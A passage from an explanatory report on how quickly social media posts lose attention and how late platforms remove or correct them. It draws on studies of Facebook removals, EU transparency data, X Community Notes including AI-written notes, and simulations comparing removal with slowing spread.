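The two YouTube figures differ by a factor of about 40, but both could be right. News loses attention faster than most videos, and the 24-hour definition excludes everything after the first day. Reshares and views also fade at different rates. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed videos on controversial topics, and the tweets about them, for 120 days. The tweets stopped much sooner than the views, and a video's daily views rarely fell to zero even at the end of that period. A half-life based on reshares can therefore suggest that interest in a video has ended while people are still watching it.

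Data on short videos are less precise. *Short-video Propagation Influence Rating* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tracked 117,720 videos about trending topics on five Chinese platforms, with more than half on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Likes levelled off from about the tenth day, and almost all videos had stopped gaining interactions within two weeks. The dataset has only about three readings per video, too few to calculate a half-life in hours. Still, short videos can keep attracting engagement for days, which makes the zero in Graffius's table even less credible.

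### What an average half-life hides

A few long-lived posts can dominate the mean half-life. If 99 posts have a half-life of one hour and one has a half-life of 30 days, the mean is over eight hours, although the median is still one hour. The median describes the typical post better but doesn't reflect how long the exceptional one lasts.

A second wave of attention can change a post's half-life abruptly. Without one, the railway clip from the first section would have ended with 16,000 reactions and a half-life of six hours. If a celebrity shares it a month later and it gains another 15,000, the halfway point becomes 15,500 reactions, which the clip reached after 30 hours. If it gains 17,000 instead, the halfway point is 16,500, which the clip reaches only during the second wave, so the half-life jumps to a month. The first day is the same in both cases, so the half-life is little help in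 deciding how quickly to review the clip.

Second waves also occur in practice. Sargsyan and colleagues tracked 10,591 American and German news videos at five-minute intervals and found four patterns of growth. Some videos rose fast and levelled off, some kept growing at a declining rate, some grew steadily, and some grew in steps, with sudden increases between plateaus. A developing story could produce such steps, but so could bots or purchased views.

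Re-uploads have the opposite effect on the statistics. If someone posts a new copy of the railway clip every week and each copy has a half-life of six hours, the average stays at six hours even though people keep watching the footage for months. Half-lives of individual posts therefore underestimate how long harmful material circulates, particularly intimate images and scams that people upload repeatedly.

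### The shape of the decay

*Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) used data on a million users and thousands of news stories and found that attention faded more slowly than exponential decay would predict. Sargsyan and colleagues cite a two-year study of YouTube in which a single long power-law decay dominated more than 60% of news videos.

Crane and Sornette linked the speed of the decay to the cause of the burst. In their model, a burst can begin with an external shock, such as a website featuring a video, or build up as people tell each other about the video. After an external shock, the decay also depends on whether viewers pass the video on, that is, whether n* is close to 1. The model predicts that daily views fall as 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak and p depends on the type of burst. Their data gave the following values for p, and the last column follows from them.

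| Type of burst | Typical p | Share of all views on the peak day | Views ten days after the peak, relative to one day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| External shock, little sharing | 1.4 | 80–100% | 4% |
| External shock, much sharing | 0.6 | 20–80% | 25% |
| Internal growth by word of mouth | 0.2 | Up to 20% | 63% |

Removing content a day after its peak would prevent little further viewing in the first group but a great deal in the third. Internal bursts also give more warning because views climb before the peak. External shocks show almost no earlier growth, so a circuit breaker triggered by a rising trend would probably activate too late.

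The classes are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. Crane and Sornette first sorted the bursts by the share of views on the peak day and then compared the exponents. *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009) reports that the exponents of the three groups overlap, which casts doubt on how robust the classes are. The data also come from an early version of YouTube.

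When p is below 1, the half-life depends on how long researchers keep counting. Views up to time T grow roughly in proportion to T^(1−p), so the half-life is T × 2^(−1/(1−p)). With p = 0.6, that is about 18% of the observation period, or five days for a 30-day period and 21 days for a 120-day period. Real videos must eventually fade faster than this, or their total views would grow without limit. Until they do, a half-life means very little unless the observation period is also reported.

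### Topics are turning over faster

*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) studied whole topics instead of single posts. It tracked the world's 50 most popular hashtags every hour, using a corpus of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags rose to their peaks and fell from them faster, but the peaks did not get higher. The study found similar acceleration in books, cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions, but hardly any in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations.

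This is compatible with the growing half-lives that Graffius reports for X. A topic can disappear sooner even if each post about it lasts longer, and the two sets of data cover different years.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the acceleration with a model in which topics grow by imitation, become boring as people consume more content about them, and compete for limited attention. For one topic on its own, the volume of content peaks at K r_p/(2 r_c) and adds up to 2K/r_c over the topic's life, where r_p is the rate at which people produce content, r_c is the rate at which they consume it, and K is the capacity for attention. If production doubles and consumption stays the same, the peak doubles, the topic comes and goes in half the time, and the total does not change. Generative AI makes content easier to produce without giving anyone more time to read, so the model suggests shorter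 bursts with higher peaks, which would leave reviewers less time. This extrapolates from a deliberately simple model, and in the Twitter data production and consumption seem to have grown together.

### One big broadcast or many small shares

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined about a billion cascades of links to news, videos, images and petitions on Twitter, from July 2011 to June 2012. The study needed so many because large cascades are very rare. Only about one item in a thousand became even moderately popular, and about one in a million became a viral hit. More than 99% of cascades ended within a single generation, as *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had reported.

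Goel and colleagues measured each cascade's structural virality, which is just under 2 for a pure broadcast of any size and higher for long chains of sharing. Popular items spread in almost every possible way, from pure broadcasts to deep, branching trees. But structural virality was usually low and hardly increased with cascade size, so an item's popularity depended mostly on its largest single broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that broadcasting also dominates the largest cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo.

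False news may be an exception. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories also reached more people and formed longer chains. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found longer chains for fake news on Weibo too, although one of its examples, a fake story with 600 people in its cascade, spread almost entirely by broadcast.

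Larger cascades tend to be deeper whatever they contain, which complicates the comparison. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. False news seems to spread in much the same way as true news, except that each post leads to slightly more reposts. A platform therefore can't expect to recognise a false story by the shape of its cascade, and a speed limit triggered by shape would catch true stories as well. Juul and Ugander also applied their test to Goel and colleagues' data, where the differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained.

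A limit on resharing works best on deep cascades, where a small cut in each generation compounds. A broadcast has only one generation, so a 10% cut in sharing reduces reposts by about 10%. The effect on the audience can be smaller still. If 90% of the people who see a post follow the account that published it, even a complete ban on resharing would reduce the audience by at most 10%. To slow such a post, the platform has to limit how widely it shows the original.

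Recommendation feeds have the same weakness, even when no famous account is involved. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app that opens on a feed of recommended short videos, with 4.7 million on Bilibili, a platform for longer videos. The top 0.1% of videos received 58.8% of first-week views on Kuaishou and 28.9% on Bilibili. Ordinary creators were also more likely to produce a hit on Kuaishou, so a harmful video can spread widely even if its creator has few followers. A limit on resharing would affect such a video mainly indirectly, if the recommendation system treats shares as a sign of interest.

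This concentration could help a circuit breaker. Users uploaded the Kuaishou videos over 15 days, so the top 0.1% amounts to about 16,500 videos a day, a large but manageable number to review. These videos account for more than half of all views. However, nobody knows at upload which videos will be hits, and a view threshold identifies them only after they have started to spread. A lower threshold identifies hits earlier but also sends many more videos to reviewers.

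Ordinary WhatsApp chats have no recommendation system, so a message spreads only when people forward it. Sharing between individuals can also produce enormous cascades on public platforms. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest on Facebook, from images that people reshared with one tap to the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, in which participants filmed themselves and nominated others to do the same. Cascades that demanded more effort spread more slowly, which supports the idea that adding friction slows spread. But people were more likely to take part when they faced social pressure to do so, as those nominated in public did, so the Ice Bucket Challenge became huge despite the effort.

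## Measurements of how late removal comes

To work out what a removal achieved, researchers need to know when the post disappeared and how much attention it would have attracted had it stayed up. Facebook publishes neither for individual posts, so researchers have estimated both from outside the company. In the EU, large platforms have to publish the dates of their removals, but not how many people saw the posts. On X, researchers can see when a correction appeared on a post and how often people reposted that post before and after the correction.

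### Facebook around the Capitol riot

Goldstein and colleagues studied how well Facebook moderated posts around the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They had not set up a system in advance to record removals, so they reused data from an earlier study of election misinformation. That study had followed the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers, from mainstream outlets to niche sites known for false stories. Once a day, a program had searched CrowdTangle, Facebook's transparency tool, for new posts and updated the engagement counts of older ones. In September 2021, Goldstein and colleagues checked which posts were missing and used the daily updates to estimate when each had disappeared.

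The pages published about two million posts between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021, and 10,811 of those posts disappeared. About a third of these disappeared along with their whole page, so the researchers analysed them separately.

Daily checks give only a rough idea of when a post was removed. A post last seen 21 hours after publication may have stayed up for almost another day. Posts that appeared and vanished between two checks never entered the data, which biases the sample towards late removals.

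In the three-week baseline period before the riot, 3,843 posts disappeared, or 0.28% of those published. The median removed post was last seen 21 hours after publication, so the median removal delay was between 21 and 45 hours. Facebook posts collected 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, though, so even this delay, which would be quick for a careful human review, left time for most of the engagement to occur. The removed posts had already received 3.8 million reactions, comments and shares, and removal prevented about one million more, or 21.2% of the expected total. Exponential decay with a 105-minute half-life would leave only 0.02% to prevent after 21 hours, so the much higher observed share is further evidence that engagement has a long tail.

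| Date of removal | Posts removed | Engagement before removal | Prevented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 January | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 21.2% |
| 4–11 January | 1,171 | 3.3 million | 25.8% |
| From 12 January | 2,300 | 3.3 million | 14.9% |

Removal was about as fast in the week of the riot as before it. On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of those who claimed that Trump had won the election. Much older posts began to disappear the next day. From then on, nearly half of the removals came more than 30 hours after publication, and these late removals prevented only 0.6% of the posts' expected engagement.

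The Facebook page of I Love My Freedom, which is associated with an online clothing retailer, is an extreme case. Posts that later disappeared accounted for 91.5% of its engagement, but they stayed up for an average of 8.5 days, so their removal prevented only about 6% of engagement. Faster reviewers might not have helped, because the posts may not have clearly broken Facebook's rules when they appeared. The delay came from the time Facebook took to change the rules.

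### The few posts that mattered most

Goldstein and colleagues call a post viral if it reaches 14,600 reactions, comments and shares. Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed in the baseline period were viral, but they received 44.8% of the engagement with removed posts. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 reactions, comments and shares, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post.

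Viral posts also stayed up slightly longer, with a median of 24 hours, but they kept attracting engagement for longer too. Within a day, 78% of ordinary posts had reached four-fifths of their lifetime engagement, compared with 55% of viral posts. These two differences almost cancelled out, so removal prevented 22.0% of engagement with viral posts and 20.5% with ordinary ones.

In absolute terms, removing a viral post prevented an average of 7,289 reactions, comments and shares, 48 times as many as removing an ordinary post. A platform that can speed up only a few reviews should therefore start with the posts that are spreading most widely. *Too little, too late* (2023), by New York University's Cybersecurity for Democracy, recommended manual review of posts that show signs of going viral, in addition to slowing the spread of content generally.

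### Estimating what removal prevented

Nobody can observe the engagement that a deleted post would have received, so Goldstein and colleagues estimated it from the surviving posts on the same page. For each page, they averaged these posts' engagement at each age to get a typical decay curve. If a deleted post was last seen at 21 hours, they counted all engagement on the curve after 21 hours as prevented. They calculated separate curves for viral posts, combining data from all pages if a page had too few viral posts.

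The researchers tested the method on 10,000 surviving posts by pretending to delete them at realistic times and comparing the predicted engagement with what the posts had received. The predicted total was within 3.2% of the true total for ordinary posts and within 4.5% for viral ones. Predictions for individual posts were much less accurate, so the method is suitable for large groups of posts but not for single removals.

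The test cannot show whether deleted posts would have behaved like posts that stayed up. If a deleted post was doing unusually well, the method assigns it only the average remainder for its page, which understates what removal prevented. Posts also count as viral only once they cross the threshold, so a deletion that stopped a post just short of it would look like a minor success. The daily checks lead to an overestimate, because reactions that arrived between the last sighting and the removal count as prevented. For this reason, Goldstein and colleagues think their figure is probably too high.

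Facebook probably removed most of the posts, but this is also uncertain because page owners may have deleted posts or made them private. About 90% of removals in the baseline period came within 30 hours, and the rest were much more spread out. This pattern held across pages, which suggests a common process. The wave of removals after Facebook's announcement also suggests that Facebook was responsible. However, one page owner, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, confirmed that it takes down posts about missing children once the children are found. Its 185 removed posts had a median lifetime of 2.4 days, compared with 0.9 days for all removed posts.

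The researchers could not tell what was wrong with most of the posts because the data did not include their images and videos. If most of the removed posts were spam, the prevented share of 21% is weak evidence of how Facebook handles incitement or convincing fakes.

The prevented share also covers only posts that went online and later came down, so it is a good measure of late removal but a poor one of moderation as a whole. Suppose a platform blocks 90 of 100 equally popular violating posts at upload and removes the other ten late, preventing 21% of the engagement those ten would have had. The prevented share would be 21%, but the platform would have prevented 92% of the engagement on all 100 posts. The data also leave out violating posts that the platform never removes, and counting them would lower the 92% figure.

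### Three languages in 2023

Some of the same researchers later repeated the measurement with a system designed for it. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) call the prevented share "prevented dissemination". They trained a model to predict each post's future engagement instead of relying on the average for its page.

According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*, the team followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023. It checked English posts every six hours and the less numerous Ukrainian and Russian posts every two hours.

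| | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 12,864 | 1,071 | 2,223 |
| Share of all posts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Engagement held by the top 1% of posts | 58% | 45% | 57% |

Removal prevented 24–30% of the posts' predicted engagement. This is close to the earlier result, despite more frequent checks, a different prediction method and a less exceptional period in US politics. The low share in the earlier study is therefore unlikely to have resulted only from its daily checks or the riot. However, both studies looked only at public pages, and engagement with posts in small private groups may follow a very different pattern.

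How well a platform can prioritise posts for review depends partly on the language. If reviewers could identify the top 1% of posts early enough, checking them would cover 58% of engagement in English but only 45% in Ukrainian.

Posts took a median of three hours to receive half of their engagement, longer than the 105 minutes Graffius gave for Facebook that year. After 48 hours, they had received 83.5% of their total. Exponential decay with a three-hour half-life would have left almost no engagement still to come by then, so these data also point to a long tail. That tail may be why removal prevented as much engagement as it did.

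According to Edelson, most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, although the study did not establish why each post was removed. Edelson also argues that the problem comes from combining slow moderation with a fast feed, and that neither is necessarily a problem on its own.

### Removal delays in the EU's database

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database whenever they remove or restrict content. Each statement gives the dates of the content's creation and of the decision. Truong and colleagues took five platforms' 2024 statements that listed illegality as the reason and estimated each platform's mean removal delay by fitting an exponential curve.

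| Platform | Decisions | Fitted mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues consider these estimates optimistic because the curves give too little weight to very long delays. The platform averages also combine very different kinds of content. About 92% of the YouTube decisions concerned copyright, with a mean delay of 276 days, so YouTube's average mostly reflects how long it takes to find and remove copied material. The mean delay for hate speech was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. YouTube's privacy cases averaged 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. TikTok's means ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud, and the mean for intimate images shared without consent was six days.

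These delays seem to conflict with those that Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) report in *The DSA Transparency Database*. They analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. TikTok made 89% of its moderation decisions on the day the content was posted. Facebook made 72% within a week, whereas YouTube made 70.7% after more than 30 days.

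The TikTok figures differ mainly because the two studies count different decisions. TikTok submitted about 185 million statements in those 100 days, while Truong and colleagues used roughly 90,000 statements about illegal content for the whole of 2024. On almost every platform, more than 99% of decisions enforced the platform's own rules rather than the law. TikTok reported that 92% of its decisions were fully automated, and more than half concerned text, not video. The 89% therefore mostly describes violations that software can recognise at once. The six-day mean describes a small group of posts that TikTok classified as illegal, which can require more investigation.

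A same-day decision can also come late. The analysis counts delay in whole days, so a post that appears just after midnight and comes down just before the next midnight has a delay of zero. If its engagement had a three-hour half-life, the post would have received most of it by then.

Flaws in the database make some delays look longer or shorter than they were. When a platform acts against an account, the "creation date" may be the day the user registered, so suspending a ten-year-old account for a post made that morning could count as a ten-year delay. More than half of Facebook's and Instagram's decisions restricted accounts. Some of the longest delays in the 2024 data may have a similar cause.

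X's data are the least credible. The company reported that it had made every decision on the day the content appeared and without any automation, although its transparency report describes automated moderation. X also labelled 99.8% of the content as "synthetic media", the database's category for material such as AI-generated images, but its transparency report lists violent speech and harassment as the most common content violations. The early database is therefore not a reliable source on how quickly X removes AI-generated material. Truong and colleagues left X out of their analysis for similar reasons.

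### What a one-day delay achieves in a simulation

Because the database has no view counts, Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how the delays affect users. Their model has 10,006 accounts, connected in a network derived from real Twitter followers. At each step, a simulated user may write a post, reshare one from the feed or do nothing. Users tend to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. Each illegal post has the same chance of removal at every step, and removal deletes it from every feed. The researchers ran the model 70 times with each removal delay and 70 times without removal.

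With a mean delay under nine hours, removal cut the spread of illegal content by about 95% or more. With a mean delay of one day, it reduced reach and impressions by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on the share of illegal content in users' feeds, and the delays on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than that.

The 60% looks much better than the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues measured on Facebook, where the median removed post was last seen after 21 hours. Part of the difference arises because removal delays vary. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of one day, 22% of illegal posts disappear within six hours and half within 17 hours. These early removals prevent the most, and Facebook's daily checks were likely to miss them.

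The content also differs. A news page can reach a large audience at once because many people follow it. In the simulation, posts travel only between followers and are not recommended to strangers, so removal has more time to interrupt them. Truong and colleagues also assume that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones and equally easy to detect, whatever makes them illegal.

A third reason is that posts seem to spread slowly in the model. It takes users' activity per step from daily averages and calculates the chance of removal per step from the delay in days, so each step appears to represent a day. If so, it cannot show what happens in the first few hours, when real posts receive most of their attention. The formula for exponentially distributed delays also suggests slow spread, because removal with a mean delay of one day would prevent 60% only if posts had a half-life of about 25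 hours. With the three-hour half-life that Edelson and colleagues found on Facebook, it would prevent only 15%.

The simulation's estimate may therefore be reasonable for material people keep seeking out, such as a pirated film, but it is probably too optimistic for a fake news clip. Its broader finding, that removal loses most of its effect between a few hours and a few weeks, depends less on the exact pace.

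### Fast decisions about old posts

The database shows that illegal content typically stayed up for weeks, but platforms' own reports suggest much faster removal. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms reported a median time from notice to action of less than 24 hours in 2024. In 2022, under earlier German and Austrian laws, platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours.

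Both can be correct, because the notice-to-action time leaves out everything before the first report. If a pirated film is online for nine months before the rights holder reports it, and the platform deletes it that evening, halving the response time would barely change how long the film was available. A legal deadline that starts with the report also leaves out the time before it.

Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the long delays probably comes before anyone detects or reports the content. This is plausible but hard to verify. The platforms' reports do not give separate times for illegal content, and a median can hide many slow decisions. If a platform handled 60% of reports within an hour and took two months over the others, its median would still be under an hour. The database does not record when the platform first learned of a post, so the delay cannot be divided into the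 time before and after the report. Truong and colleagues recommend adding that date.

Long delays also do not always mean that many people saw the content. A video with few viewers is less likely to be reported, so it can stay up for years while doing little harm. The fitted means give such a video the same weight as one with millions of viewers. Truong and colleagues therefore also want platforms to include follower, view or reshare counts with each decision. Meta already reports how many posts it removes and what share of all impressions goes to violating content. Goldstein and colleagues want it to publish how long the removed posts were online, how many people saw them and how much of the potential audience did not.

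### Community Notes on X

Corrections can come too late as well. On X, volunteers can propose a Community Note, a short text that adds context to a misleading post while the post stays online. Other users see the note only after enough contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts on which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. Notes that were shown publicly appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post (mean 61.4 hours). The posts collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours, when only 13.5% of the displayed notes had appeared.

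Chuai and colleagues matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, then compared how reposting changed in the two groups. Notes reduced reposts by an average of 62.0% between one and 12 hours after they appeared. The reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

Notes had a much smaller effect on the total, reducing a post's reposts over 36 hours by an average of 15.3%. In absolute terms, they prevented 446 of an expected 2,239 reposts per post, or about 20%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found a similar gap in the breadth of repost cascades, meaning the largest number of reposts at any one distance from the original. After a note appeared, further growth in breadth was 46.0% lower than expected, but the final breadth was only 11.7% lower.

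Dividing the total effect by the effect after display gives a rough estimate of how much of the spread was still to come, which is about a quarter in both studies. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), which reviews earlier research, puts it at about a fifth. If X had deleted the posts when the notes appeared, it would have prevented roughly the same share of their spread as Facebook's removals did.

Chuai and colleagues also calculated the effect of earlier notes. At two hours, notes would have reduced total reposts by 53.1%, while after 24 hours the reduction was no longer statistically significant. A note at two hours would have prevented a larger share of spread than deletion a day after posting did on Facebook, even though a note leaves the post online. The platforms and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a mild measure can limit spread more than a strict one if it is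 applied earlier.

Notes can also lead to removal. Authors later deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes, compared with 9.8% of the others. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes narrowly passed or failed the rating threshold and estimated that a visible note roughly doubles the odds of deletion. They did not know when the posts were deleted, so it is unclear how much further spread the deletions prevented.

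*Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that 91% of posts for which someone proposes a note never display one. The 15.3% reduction applies only to posts that received a visible note, so the effect on misleading posts as a whole must be much smaller.

### Whether AI has made notes faster

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose Community Notes, although human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, SpaceXAI, built the largest of these systems, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced 52% of the notes the public saw in June 2026, and that the daily number of displayed notes had grown by 86% a year after the first AI writer started.

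Some evidence suggests that AI writers are also faster. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues say that this makes notes appear earlier, but they give no overall figure for the time from post to visible note. It is therefore uncertain how far the 18-hour median has fallen.

An independent test by Li and Bakker (2026), reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, was less encouraging. Successful notes from their AI writer on X took a median of 7.38 hours to earn a helpful rating, compared with 5.90 hours for human ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their system also submitted notes at an unfavorable time, so the notes collected fewer ratings. The Community Writer may do better because it can access larger feeds of posts and start sooner.

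Even that system has to wait for posts to reach it. X supplies AI writers with posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true. In the largest feed, which requires the least evidence of doubt, one post in ten arrives within nine minutes of publication, but the median post arrives after 185 minutes. In the smallest feed, which requires the most evidence, the median is about ten hours. At least half of the posts therefore reach the AI writers too late for a note to appear within two hours of publication.

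A note needs about ten ratings from volunteers, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer. The Community Writer tries to save volunteers' time by predicting which posts are worth a note and deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor. It produces 52% of displayed notes with 22% of all ratings. *Needs More Ratings* proposes changing the rule that selects notes instead of writing more notes.

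## Simulations comparing removal with slower spread

A simulation can test both deletion and slower spread on the same false story, which a platform cannot do. Researchers fit a model to the way actual stories spread, then rerun it with a measure added to see how much total spread falls. They have to guess how users would react to the measure, and most simulations assume that users would carry on as before and that none would move to another platform.

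### Stopping a story after four hours

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) used this method on misleading stories about the 2020 US election. Dozens of analysts had tracked these stories as they appeared, and the researchers collected the tweets matching search terms for each one. They picked out "events", periods of an hour to several days in which posts about a story surged and died down. Their model fitted 454 of the 544 events well enough to use, and these events contain about 10.5 million posts.

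The model advances in steps of five minutes and tracks a quantity called virality, v, which represents how visible a story is across Twitter. The expected number of posts in each step depends on virality in the step before:

posts = exp(α + βv)

Virality fades over time but rises whenever people post:

v(now) = v(before) × δe^(−λt) + log(F)

Here F is the combined follower count of everyone who posted in the previous five minutes. For each event, the researchers estimated the baseline rate of posting (α), the effect of virality on posting (β) and how quickly attention fades (δ and λ). They then simulated all 454 events 500 times under each measure.

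| Measure | Start | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of everything about the story | After 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removal of everything about the story | After 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Circuit breaker that lowers virality by 10% | After 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | Immediately | 26.4% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 20% | Immediately | 40.3% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 40% | Immediately | 55.6% |

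A nudge here is a mild form of friction, such as a prompt to consider whether a story is accurate.

In this simulation, nobody posts about the story after the chosen removal time. To achieve that, a platform would have to block all new posts and hide everything that matched the search terms, probably including tweets that debunked the story. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call it generous to assume that a platform could detect, check and remove a story so quickly. Even so, a measure taken after four hours cannot prevent the posts that appear before then, which make up about 44% of the total.

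These delays are measured from when the story takes off, not from when each post appears, so they are not directly comparable with the removal delays measured on Facebook. A platform that takes four hours to recognise a story could delete later posts about it within seconds. The simulation also counts posts rather than views, so it leaves out one advantage of removal. Removing a post that is already online stops further views, while a circuit breaker would only reduce them.

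### Why a 10% brake comes close to removal

The "10%" circuit breaker eliminates about 81% of the posts that would have appeared after the first four hours, or about four-fifths of the reduction from total removal at the same moment.

A 10% nudge from the first minute achieves less than a 10% brake after four hours because the nudge reduces follower counts directly, while the brake reduces virality, which is a sum of logarithms. Taking 10% off virality has the same effect as raising each follower total to the power of 0.9. If the people who posted in the last five minutes have a million followers between them, the brake is equivalent to shrinking that audience to about 251,000, a cut of 75%, whereas the nudge shrinks it only to 900,000. For an audience of 10,000, the brake is equivalent to a 60% cut.

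The reductions may also accumulate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reduced virality at every five-minute step, and part of each step's virality carries over from the step before. If the reduced value carries over, a 10% reduction at each of the 12 steps in an hour leaves hour-old posts with only 28% of the influence they would otherwise still have (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

The 45.3% is therefore an estimate for a strong intervention. The paper's example of a circuit breaker is a platform that stops recommending a story. The size of that effect on virality is unknown, because virality is a quantity inside the model that no platform measures or controls. The nudge results are easier to interpret. The 26.4% for a 10% nudge is close to the result from the Hawkes model, where a 10% cut in n* shrank a cascade by 23% when n* was 0.75.

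### Acting on only some stories

Both removal and the circuit breaker depend on the platform noticing the story. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a platform that acts on only 20% of events, and found that the benefit falls dramatically. By a rough calculation, a platform that picks those events at random gets about a fifth of the full benefit.

| Measure | All events | 20% of events (estimate) |
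|---|---|---|
| Removal after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 19% |
| Removal after 4 hours | 55.6% | 11% |
| Circuit breaker after 4 hours | 45.3% | 9% |

A 10% nudge on every story would therefore prevent more posts than completely removing one story in five within half an hour. If the platform removed stories after four hours, it would have to catch nearly half of them to match the nudge. Removal could do better than these estimates if the platform caught the largest stories, since a few events account for a large share of posts. A circuit breaker triggered by how fast a story spreads might catch them, because it could act before anyone established that the story was false.

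Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that platforms should combine several measures at realistic strengths. Their modest package applies a 10% circuit breaker to 5% of content after two hours and removes a fifth of that content after four hours. It also includes a 10% nudge, keeps banned accounts off the platform, and bans verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers after they take part in three misleading stories. Together these measures reduce posts by 53.3%. A more aggressive package, with stronger measures and response times half as long, reduces them by 63.0%.

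Very little of the 53.3% reduction can come from removal or the circuit breaker. The simulation applies them to a random 5% of events, so even suppressing those events completely would reduce the total by only about 5%. The nudge alone achieves a 26.4% reduction, and most of the rest must come from the bans, which are strict because a single retweet counts as a strike. The package is good evidence for broad measures that affect every story, but it provides little evidence about whether circuit breakers work.

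The simulated users also never adapt. Real users who cannot share a post might share a screenshot of it or a link to another site. A nudge that reduces sharing by 10% on its first day may have less effect once people have seen it a hundred times.

### Delay with and without a later stop

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* examines a platform that slows messages without removing any. The researchers joined 414 public political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia around elections in 2018 and 2019. They built a network linking groups that shared a member and simulated the spread of a message through it. Users become "exposed" when the message appears in one of their groups and "infected" when they pass it on. The forwarding limit is the number of groups to which one person can send the message.

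The researchers compared limits of 256, 20 and 5. In their results section, they report that the limits slow the spread about tenfold, but in their conclusion they put the slowdown at up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256. Even with a limit of 5, a highly viral message still reaches almost everyone in the connected network.

This outcome follows largely from the design of the model. Exposed users get a new chance to forward the message at every step and, in the basic version, never lose interest. Anyone who might forward it will therefore do so eventually, and a lower limit only delays this. The simulated message reaches everyone even when its virality parameter is as low as 0.001. Real cascades usually die out, so the model exaggerates the final reach of ordinary messages. It is more realistic for messages with an n* well above 1.

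A hypothetical example shows how slower spread can make late removal more effective. Suppose a message starts with one person in a network of 100,000, and the number of people who have shared it doubles every hour under an old limit and every ten hours under a new one. Without intervention, everyone has shared it after 17 hours under the old limit and after about a week under the new one. If the platform blocks the message after five days, everyone has already shared it under the old limit, but only about 4,100 people have under the new one. If the platform blocks it after eight days, everyone has shared it under both limits, so the new limit doesn't reduce the total.

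With the limit set at five, the researchers tested a similar idea by giving messages a maximum lifetime. A message that circulates for 100 steps reaches more than half of all users, and almost everyone forwards one that lasts 150 steps. At around 50 steps, many people have seen the message but not yet forwarded it, so the researchers identify this as the time to disable forwarding for that message. This would prevent most of the forwarding, but not the exposure that had already happened.

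The length of this opportunity in hours varies by country. When the researchers added waiting times based on real images, the message reached 60% of Indian users within 200 minutes in one version of the model, even with the limit of five. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half of users, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks for 80% of users to forward it. A platform that takes a day to identify a message would therefore act much too late in India but early enough in Indonesia. The difference may be due to the Indian groups containing more automated, spam-like posting.

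WhatsApp would also struggle to identify the message, because end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading what users send. The simulation leaves out this problem, as well as other apps, repeat forwarding and private groups, where most conversations take place.

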